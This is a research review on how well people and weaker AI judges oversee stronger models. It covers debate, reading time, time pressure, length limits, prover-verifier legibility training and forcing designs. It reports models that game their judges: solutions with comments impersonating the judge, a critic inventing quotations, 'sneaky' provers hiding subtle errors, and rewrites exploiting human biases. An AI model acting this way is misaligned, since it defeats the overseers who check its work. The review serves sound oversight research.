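In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment varied the two sides' effort separately. For each of 28 questions, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A judge scored every combination, so the researchers could calculate the effect of different amounts of best-of-n sampling on either side. Each question took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning turned off, and the main judge was the weaker Qwen3.6-35B, which answered yes or no without reasoning.

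Without a critic, extra drafting raised accuracy on some tasks and lowered it on others. On ten programming questions, raising the number of drafts from 1 to 20 increased the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. On puzzles from an earlier version of ARC-AGI, extra drafts raised accuracy by about 20 points.

With a critic, the decline on programming questions disappeared. When the proposer chose its best draft from many, the number of correct solutions was about the same whether or not the critic also chose its best draft. The harm that the toy model predicted from unequal effort therefore didn't appear here, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest effect.

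One quick critique may still not offset 20 drafts. For the critic that didn't select a critique, the researchers averaged the judge's scores over its whole pool of critiques. A follow-up comment on the post attributes a large share of the benefit to this averaging and little to picking the harshest critique. A real reviewer who sees only one typical critique could gain much less.

One programming problem shows what a critic gains from more drafts. The task was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. The proposed program used the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1), which gives the right answer for the sample case. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and wrongly concluded that the formula fitted them all. In a strong one, the critic pointed out that the formula wrongly gives 6 for two arms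 of length one, and the judge then put the solution's chance of being correct at zero.

The strong critique gave 4 as the correct value, but the correct value is 5, because the first step always reaches one tip and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on average. The critic had found a case where the formula fails, despite its arithmetic error. A judge who accepts a critique because it looks decisive can reach the right verdict for a partly wrong reason, and might accept an equally confident critique of a correct program.

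Arcadia Alignment also checked whether debate's gains came simply from more text, by giving the proposer enough extra reasoning to match the length of the longest debates. Debate still did better on programming and ARC puzzles, but the extra reasoning helped more on formal proofs in Lean. On those proofs, adding a rebuttal to the critique also made the final answers worse.

### Training against a weaker judge

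*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, describes a larger test of sustained effort. Google DeepMind researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who critiqued it. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself.

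| Training signal | Peak accuracy on test problems |
| --- | --- |
| The judge's verdicts on solutions alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdicts after a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Peak accuracy rose by only about two points. Accuracy also held up after the peak, which matters more because developers working on real tasks without known answers couldn't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. As the solutions became more manipulative, the judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

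Debate didn't make the critic, Bob, honest. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but later he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Without a word limit, his critiques became long and he won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think persuading the judge by illegitimate means is the default outcome of such training unless developers restrict the players. They also cite another experiment in which solutions improved even though the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

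Bob, the critic, could recognise wrong solutions well when the researchers trained it on the correct answers, but it was much slower to learn to convince the judge that they were wrong. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to give Bob a clear signal, or that it too rarely changed its verdict. The judge's behaviour therefore partly limited how much extra effort by the critic could help here.

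To test something like a hurried review, the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice learned to exploit this judge even faster. A critique from Bob helped, and adding Alice's rebuttal brought accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone, so extra machine effort partly made up for a judge that thought less. When there was no rebuttal, Bob often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Rebuttals made the judge pay more attention to the mathematics, even though Alice began writing in capitals and accusing Bob.

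Debate training also needed more steps to reach its peak, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice. Giving Alice and Bob separate models would have doubled the memory required.

### How far AI judges can stand in for people

AI judges are cheap enough to score thousands of debates, so most of these trends come from them. They are a reasonable substitute for human judges in studying how to train models, since developers increasingly use models as graders, but they are less reliable evidence about human reviewers.

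In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people were underconfident in debates and AI judges were overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo also sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and in a quarter of those cases it was over 98% confident both times. AI judges preferred longer arguments even when those arguments were worse.

AI and human judges didn't agree on which debaters were persuasive. AI judges rated Claude 2.1 with four drafts at 79 Elo points and GPT-3.5 with 16 drafts at −60, but the two gave very similar results with human judges. Drafting effort that makes arguments better suited to an AI judge won't necessarily make them more persuasive to people, or more informative.

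Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose less clearly with extra drafts when the model selecting them was a different version of GPT-4 from the judge. The DeepMind researchers add that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, and that a person overseeing a much more capable system could fail in quite different ways.

### A trial that would settle it

None of these experiments varied both the AI systems' drafting effort and the human judges' time. A trial could do so by giving both sides of a debate either 1 draft or 16, and each judge either 2 minutes or 10, on the same questions. All transcripts should have the same word limit. Judges should be able to open the source material, because otherwise they would have little use for the extra minutes once they had finished reading. Other groups could judge a lone consultant, or a debate in which only the side defending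 the false answer gets 16 drafts.

If the pessimists are right, extra drafting should make hurried judges less accurate and do less harm to judges with more time. Advocates of debate should expect extra drafting on both sides to help both groups of judges. Extra drafting might instead help only judges who have 10 minutes, which would mean that a well-designed debate can't replace reading time.

The trial would need about 6,400 judgements, 1,600 in each of the four main groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the effect of drafting on hurried judges and its effect on unhurried ones. This assumes that judges are right about 85% of the time and that researchers use the usual 5% significance level. The total would have to be higher to allow for people judging several debates each. Detecting a 10-point difference would take a quarter as many judgements. For comparison,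 Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements over their whole project.

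## Whether more reading time improves judgement

The trial proposed above would give some judges 2 minutes and others 10. More than a century of experiments on simple choices suggests that the judges with 10 minutes would do better. In 1911, the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with how long they took to answer. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews the research that followed, in which people, monkeys and bumblebees all made more mistakes when they decided faster.

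### How evidence adds up

The leading explanation is that people collect evidence piece by piece and decide once one option is far enough ahead. Suppose each clue points to the right answer 60% of the time, and a judge decides when one answer leads by a set number of clues. With a lead of two, the judge is right 69% of the time and needs about four clues on average. Waiting for a lead of four raises accuracy to 84% but takes about 13 clues, and waiting for a lead of eight raises it to 96% but takes about 37.

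In the same model, reading more improves judgement only if the clues point to the right answer more often than not. If someone has chosen the text so that each clue points to the right answer only 40% of the time, a judge who waits until one answer leads by two clues is wrong 69% of the time, and one who waits for a lead of eight is wrong 96% of the time.

When researchers set deadlines for a choice between two options, accuracy usually rises quickly at first and then levels off. One common way to describe the curve is:

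accuracy = c − (c − 50%) × 2^(−(t − t₀)/h)

Here t is the time taken, t₀ is the time a person needs to do better than guessing, c is the highest accuracy the person can reach, and h is the time needed to halve the remaining gap to c. For example, if c is 90%, t₀ is 0.5 minutes and h is 1 minute, accuracy reaches 70% after 1.5 minutes, 80% after 2.5 minutes and 85% after 3.5 minutes.

Extra time brings a judge closer to c, the limit on their accuracy, but doesn't raise it. If the judge can't open the source document or lacks the knowledge to recognise a false step, c may be low, and the judge may get most of the benefit of time within minutes. People also differ in how fast they approach their limit. Heitz and a colleague had people identify the middle letter in a row of distracting ones under deadlines of 200 to 700 milliseconds. Those with low working-memory capacity seemed to reach the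 same peak accuracy as the others, but more slowly. A deadline that suits one reviewer may therefore be too short for another.

These choices take a second or less, so they give no reason to expect the same numbers for a long argument. They also give people unusually little chance to waste time. In *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, two monkeys judged moving patterns more accurately when they answered more slowly. The researchers inferred that the monkeys had used the extra time to gather evidence, since delay alone wouldn't have made them more accurate. A reviewer with ten minutes, however, may stop after two or spend all ten on the wrong paragraph.

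### Ninety seconds with a long story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) limited how long judges could look at a passage. The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, who chose between two answers to questions from the QuALITY dataset. They could first read the question and the answers. They then had 90 seconds to look at the passage and any help that came with it, and another 30 seconds to settle on an answer.

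The task had three versions. In the first, workers had only the passage. In the second, they also had short quotations that writers had picked out to support each answer, and could click on one to find it in the passage. The third added a written argument for each answer. Workers did worst with only the passage and best when they had the quotations without the arguments.

Most workers didn't use all their time. The median time was 69 seconds with only the passage, 54 with quotations, and 57 with quotations and arguments. In pilot rounds with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, the limit made almost no difference, and people were slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90.

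The pay may partly explain why the workers hurried. They earned $0.15 per question and another $0.40 if they were right. Parrish and colleagues chose a low base rate and a large bonus to discourage guessing, but this scheme also rewarded speed. A worker who is right 65% of the time earns $0.41 per question on average, or $24.60 an hour at one question a minute. At 90 seconds per question, even a worker who is always right earns only $22 an hour. As long as there were more questions to answer, taking the extra half minute would have reduced a worker's earnings.

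Both review times compared in the pilots were also very short. Most of the passages were stories of about 5,000 words. At an average reading speed for fiction, a person can read about 5% of such a story in 60 seconds and 10% in 120. Workers also had to fit the arguments into that time. Each argument could be 500 characters long and came with an average of 2.4 quotations of up to 250 characters. At full length, the arguments and quotations for both answers would total nearly 400 words and take about 90 seconds to read. Workers who read the arguments may have had less time for the quotations and the passage, which would help explain why the arguments added nothing.

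Parrish and colleagues also found no correlation between how long workers took on average and how accurate they were. This is weak evidence about the effect of time, because the workers chose their own pace. A skilled reader might finish quickly and still be more accurate than a struggling reader who takes longer. Heitz makes the same point about laboratory tasks, where researchers can separate skill from caution only if they control how long people take.

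### Five minutes and a second round

The writers in this experiment had not seen the opposing argument, so the same group added a round of counter-arguments in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They first ran a pilot with no time limit, in which the better judges took a median of 73 seconds over the first set of material, 56 seconds over the second, and 117 seconds once they could open the passage. For the main experiment, they kept only the best 16 of the 32 pilot judges and relaxed the earlier study's time limit to 5 minutes per judgement.

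Judges could also decline to answer. At first, the scoring rewarded them for answering if they were at least 60% sure. The researchers later raised this to 75%, which made wrong answers more costly. These are the results after the second round:

| Sureness needed to answer | Material | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, of answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
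| 60% | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

When the researchers excluded unanswered questions, neither the arguments, the second round nor the scoring rule had a significant effect on accuracy. Under the first scoring rule, judges without arguments were right on 74.8% of questions in both rounds, so up to five more minutes in the second round did not improve their accuracy. The stricter rule made judges answer fewer questions but hardly improved the accuracy of the answers they gave.

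These results look worse for debate than those of Khan's group, whose human judges were right 88% of the time, but those judges couldn't read the story and got all their information from the debaters. The judges in both experiments by Parrish and colleagues could search the passage, with quotations to show them where to look. Arguments may add little for a reviewer who has the document and knows which part to check.

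Neither experiment is a good test of reading time. The pilots changed the time limit by only a minute, and the follow-up changed the judges, the pay and the format as well as the limit. The experiments do show that a longer limit may have no effect if people stop before reaching it.

### Judges who decided when to stop

Michael and colleagues set no time limit but lowered the judge's score slightly for each extra round. Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human consultant, a significant difference (p = 0.04). The debates were also 68% as long as the consultancies, and judges ended them after an average of 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

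An average round of debate gave the judge 0.09 bits of information about the right answer, more than the penalty of 0.05. A round of consultancy gave 0.01 bits, much less than the penalty. Judges scored −0.89 on average in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Someone who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, so by this measure the judges in consultancies did worse on average despite spending longer on the question.

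This advantage disappeared when GPT-4 took the experts' roles, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much evidence per round as the human experts and often repeated itself, so another round gave the judge little new information.

Judges in the human debates sometimes stopped too soon. In 25% of the debates they got wrong, they decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, they changed their minds and ended the debate immediately, so nobody could challenge their new reasoning. Overconfidence probably contributed. When judges were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. Under the scoring rule, a judge who says 95% but is right 88% of the time loses 0.58 points on average, as much as the penalty for 11 more rounds.

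However, the judges got only about 25 debates wrong, so a third is about eight debates. It's also unclear how often judges who stopped after one round were right. If they were right as often as everyone else, stopping early may not have been the problem. More rounds also wouldn't fix every mistake, because in 38% of the misjudged debates the judge had overlooked a clear argument the honest debater had already made.

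Michael and colleagues also hid from judges how long each debater took to write. Dishonest debaters often needed longer, so a judge could have guessed who was lying from which speech arrived later. The interface therefore showed neither speech until both debaters had finished. Unusually long thinking by an AI system before it answers might be a similar clue to dishonesty, but it can also mean that the question is hard. If developers trained a system on the verdicts of judges who used this clue, the system might learn to hide it.

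### Judges who had to wait

A minimum reading time could slow down judges who stop early or skim. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, required their 369 participants to spend a minimum time on each speech in a debate before opening the next. They also excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute or failed a question about the story.

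Each participant read one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They used four techniques: anchoring (making early information dominate), logical fallacies, technical jargon and extra length.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. This effect is measured from a neutral midpoint, so switching the manipulation from one side to the other changed the vote by about 17 points. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but its interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3. None of the four techniques had a significant effect on its own, and the experiment was too small to tell whether some work better than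 others.

A minimum reading time didn't make people immune to the manipulation. But every participant had to wait, so the experiment can't show whether the manipulation would have worked better on people who were free to rush. Other design choices probably made the effect larger than in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues used a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. More importantly, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged. In a real debate, the opponent could have pointed out the fallacy or asked what the jargon meant, and advocates of debate rely on such replies.

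The participants also had trouble with the cases. They picked the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which averages close to chance. Speaking order had a larger effect than the manipulation. People who don't understand the evidence well may be especially easy to sway by how it is presented.

Readers' verdicts seemed to depend on what they paid attention to. Among those who explained their verdict, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, while others did so 63% of the time. Neither comparison proves that better attention caused better verdicts, because people who are good at detective puzzles may also notice more.

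### Time pressure when an AI system gives advice

Reviewers often start with an AI system's recommendation and have to decide whether to follow it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues studied this decision in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), using logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens. The best medicine scored 1 point, an acceptable but inferior one scored half a point, and a wrong one scored nothing. The AI system's recommendations averaged 0.70 points.

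In the main experiment, 316 people solved as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. About half of them saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle and a clock for the whole session. They could keep working after the countdown reached zero. The last two columns give the share of the AI system's wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed.

| AI advice | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds, no timer | Seconds, timer | Bad advice followed, no timer | Bad advice followed, timer |
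| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Without advice, people under time pressure took about half as long and scored much lower. With advice, their scores barely fell, but those who saw the advice alongside the puzzle followed bad recommendations 18 percentage points more often. Since 40% of the AI system's recommendations were wrong or inferior, they gave about seven more of its bad answers per 100 puzzles. The system was right often enough that this had little effect on their scores. An overall accuracy score can hide a decline in checking, which would do more harm if the system made worse mistakes.

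Hurrying can still be a sensible choice. A person who spends 76 seconds on each puzzle finishes about 16 in 20 minutes and earns about 12 points. At 41 seconds each, they finish about 29 and earn nearly 22, but the points they lose to bad answers also double, from just under 4 to nearly 8. For a reviewer with a long queue, the better speed depends on whether a missed error is worse than an item that nobody reviews.

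People also took less time than the countdown allowed, and the habit of hurrying seemed to last. In a smaller experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. After one timed block, people stayed fast in the next untimed one. Reviewers may therefore keep skimming even after their team clears its backlog.

Experts react to time pressure too, though the evidence is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They worked alone, then two weeks later repeated the task with an AI system's estimates. A 10-second countdown accompanied half of the images in each round.

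The countdown increased the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with AI. The experts also gave the AI system's estimate significantly more weight under time pressure, 0.54 instead of 0.48 on a scale from ignoring it to adopting it fully. But time pressure had no significant overall effect on accuracy across all four conditions.

Rosbach and colleagues then looked for cases in which an expert switched from the right side of a medically important threshold to the wrong side after seeing bad advice. This happened in about 7% of assessments, with or without the countdown. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure (27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4), but each condition had only 19 cases. Most of the participants had more than 15 years of experience, and experience made people less dependent on the AI system, so less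 experienced staff might be more affected.

### What people do with extra time

People who take longer to decide don't always judge better. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who could lose money for mistakes spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI system's advice, but their accuracy didn't improve. Time pressure made people less accurate and more likely to follow bad advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that people checking facts took longer with every form of AI assistance, and longest when they had only search results to read. Some of a reviewer's extra time may therefore go into reading the assistance.

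Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to act as city council members and decide whether to accept a company's offer. The company had polluted the town's water and offered to help clean it up if the council dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay explaining their decision. In an earlier pilot with no time limit, people took 20 minutes on average.

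The researchers also varied when people could use a chatbot that had access to all of the documents. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and assessments of how trustworthy a source was, and lost points for invented facts, repetition and writing errors. The average scores were:

| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
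| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Twenty more minutes doubled or tripled the scores of people who began on their own, but did much less for people who had the chatbot from the start. In the 10-minute groups, early access was an advantage, probably because the chatbot could summarise documents that people had no time to read. The evidence that the benefit of extra time depends on whether people start with the chatbot is much stronger than the evidence for Zhi and colleagues' conclusion that early access hurts performance when there is enough time. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, because no two of the four 30-minute groups differed significantly in their essay scores.

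Their records suggest why. People who began alone looked at more documents while writing when they had 30 minutes, and came up with about two more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them. People who began with the chatbot added almost none. Afterwards, people who had the chatbot throughout were worse at judging which sources to trust than people who never had it, and could summarise about two of the seven documents rather than three.

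A person reviewing finished AI work usually begins with the AI's answer, much like the participants who had the chatbot from the start. If the same pattern holds, 30 minutes with that answer may help little more than 10, unless the reviewer first spends some of the time on the source material. Similarly, in the alien puzzles, people under time pressure who had to answer before seeing the advice followed 44% of the bad recommendations, compared with 59% for those who saw it at once, and took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. But checking an essay differs from writing one. A reviewer looks for faults in someone else's argument rather than building a new one, so a good draft might lead the reviewer to the right documents sooner.

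## Whether shorter answers and enforced pauses improve judgement

Extra time helps only if reviewers use it well, so some researchers have tried to change what reviewers see, or what they do before they see it. A length budget limits how much text an AI system may show the reviewer per item. Reviewers read less, but the system can draft as much as before. Training for legibility makes the system put some of its drafting effort into making its answers easier to check. Delaying the answer gives reviewers time to think, and requiring them to commit to a view before they see it makes them use that time.

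### Length budgets

A length budget can even increase the search behind each word the reviewer sees. In the earlier example of best-of-n sampling, a machine wrote 64 drafts of 500 words and showed one of them. With a limit of 100 words, the same 32,000 words would produce 320 drafts. The reviewer could read the winner in 25 seconds instead of two minutes, but the machine would have written 320 words for every word shown, instead of 64.

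*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how the length of a model's explanation affects people's confidence in its answer. Each of 179 participants saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest responses had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

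Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, people rated the right one as more likely to be correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with nine-word responses, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

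Cutting an explanation from 115 words to nine would save about 27 seconds of reading, apparently without making judgement worse. But these readers had little to check an explanation against. Most lacked specialist knowledge, and on the trivia questions they were instructed not to look anything up. When people overruled a model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A reviewer who knows the subject, or has the source document open, might learn more from a long explanation, or might use the 27 seconds saved by a short one to check something.

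Wording that accurately conveyed the model's confidence helped people more than brevity did. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the model's stated confidence matched its internal confidence. In those cases, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right, and their estimates better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. They had a better idea of when to doubt the model, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve.

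Long answers may deserve less confidence. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research in which verbose answers were often less accurate and tended to come with signs that the model was uncertain. A length limit would remove a misleading cue, but it could also remove information a reviewer needs. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied on wrong answers most when they saw no explanation, less when they saw part of the AI system's solution, and least when they saw all of it.

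Shortening a chain of reasoning carries a similar risk. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can seem coherent from one step to the next and still skip something that only a stronger model could fill in. It also cites evidence that models do worse when their reasoning is shorter. Limiting the text a reviewer sees therefore seems safer than limiting the reasoning a model does beforehand.

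An AI judge might detect when an answer has been shortened too much. *Judging the Judges* (2026) paired 25 complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length, and all five AI judges could recognise the complete ones. Claude did so 96% of the time and slightly preferred original answers to versions padded with filler. Some AI judges can therefore distinguish completeness from length.

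Debate experiments often impose word limits, but nobody seems to have tested how such limits affect people's ability to catch errors when an AI system shows them the best of many drafts.

### Training for legibility

A short answer can still be hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied legibility, or how easily a reader can check a solution. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve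 legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

The researchers then tried a training game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In the main version, the verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. Each round works as follows:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
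2. The prover receives other problems and a randomly chosen role. In the helpful role, it earns a high reward for a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a high reward for an incorrect solution that convinces the verifier.
3. This continues until the sneaky solutions are as convincing as the helpful ones.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

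Solutions that fooled one verifier are used to train the next, so the sneaky prover has to find subtler errors. In one example from late in training, it calculated the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It set out every step clearly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it counted four gallons instead of three.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds per solution. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds of training. By the end of training, the solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before it, and far more of them were correct.

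The more legible answers were less accurate, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the method improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% and 80%, respectively.

The game also trains a model to hide errors. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions. In a pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on. This evidence is weak because everyone saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results.

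The training made the verifier more resistant to search. Verifiers from later rounds more often chose a correct solution when they picked the most convincing one from a pool in which half were wrong. But much of the benefit may depend on having known answers. In a variant closer to RLHF, the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. The verifier still became somewhat harder to fool, but people in the same flawed pilot judged the solutions no more accurately.

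The verifier's size also matters. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the main one, and the solutions were accurate but hard to follow when it was as large as the prover. The tasks were all grade-school mathematics. Because every judge in the main test had 45 seconds, the experiment doesn't show how much reading time a more legible answer can save.

Still, the basic idea fits other evidence about people. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only if checking them took less effort than solving the task alone.

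Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee built such a system with Llama 2 and a small Qwen model. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions had the right answer, so the rewriting lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee's own version of the original game reached only 22.3%. But the rewriting model has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems, and a clear presentation could make a wrong answer more believable. Kim and Lee didn't test the solutions on people.

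Other researchers have used a verifier when a model answers a question rather than during training. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), 59% of the answers a verifier accepted on Humanity's Last Exam were right, compared with 31% of the rest. That could help a reviewer decide where to look first, but it doesn't show that people found the answers easier to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently, and that some use an AI judge to estimate what a person could follow.

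### Waiting, or answering first

Cognitive forcing functions are design features, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine, that interrupt a quick judgement and push people to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features on 199 people who received advice from a simulated AI system. One design made people wait 30 seconds for the advice, an idea based on a 2019 finding by Park and colleagues that a slow algorithm improved users' accuracy. Another made people answer first and then let them revise. The third showed the advice only to people who asked for it.

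Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues compared the three designs with no advice and with ordinary advice, which appeared immediately with an explanation.

| Measure | No advice | Ordinary advice | Forcing designs |
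| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice about the ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow bad advice but didn't make them more accurate overall, probably because people also rejected more good advice. When the AI system was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary advice and 67% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs could still be worthwhile if accepting a bad recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a good one. But on the questions the AI system got wrong, people using these designs still did far worse than people who had no advice.

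The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting. Waiting does take a lot of time, though. Thirty seconds on each of 13 questions adds up to six and a half minutes, while the whole study of 26 questions took people 15 minutes on average.

There is mixed evidence for Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People found the forcing designs more complex than ordinary advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their ratings of trust, difficulty and willingness to use the system didn't differ significantly. However, people who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

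People who enjoy mental effort seemed to benefit more. When the AI system was wrong, the share of their complete answers that were correct rose from 2% to 11%. For other people it rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't significant. Both groups got much better at choosing the ingredient.

Answering first also helped in Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles. But the benefit for people seems modest compared with that for Zhou's AI judge, which almost stopped accepting wrong answers under a similar rule.

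### Delays that only make an answer seem careful

A delay can also change what people think of an answer without making them examine it more closely. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's answer to begin. Many took a slow response as a sign that the AI system was deliberating, though some lost patience at 20 seconds and one wondered whether the internet connection had failed. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than the other two groups did (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, *Worth the Wait?*, 2026). These ratings don't measure whether anyone became better at spotting errors.

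Chen and colleagues studied the French government's site compar:IA, where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. When a model had already answered the same opening question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it, or showed the old one all at once. Among the 265 texts that appeared both ways, the same text won on average 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the instant version incorrect more often.

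In 324,029 conversations, answers delayed because the services running the models were overloaded were not detectably more likely to win visitors' votes, and each doubling of the wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. Follow-up questions are one way to check an answer, so a slow chatbot might receive less scrutiny. Developers who train on such votes could reward how an answer appears on the screen as well as what it says.

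### Thinking before the machine writes

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested prior commitment in a longer task, asking 398 people to write an essay about the four-day working week. One group could have a chatbot write text from the start. In the commitment group, the chatbot offered only guidance until the person had written down a position and an argument for it. A delay group also began with guidance only, but was due to get the writing feature at the same times as people in the commitment group had, whatever the delay group's members had written by then. A fourth group had no AI.

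Everyone then checked eight AI-written passages of 150 words against the sources, without AI help. Half of the passages contained a deliberate flaw. These are the average times in minutes:

| Group | Writing | Checking | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 22.6 | 21.0 | 43.6 |
| Chatbot writes from the start | 23.3 | 22.2 | 45.5 |
| Commitment first | 28.0 | 17.4 | 45.4 |
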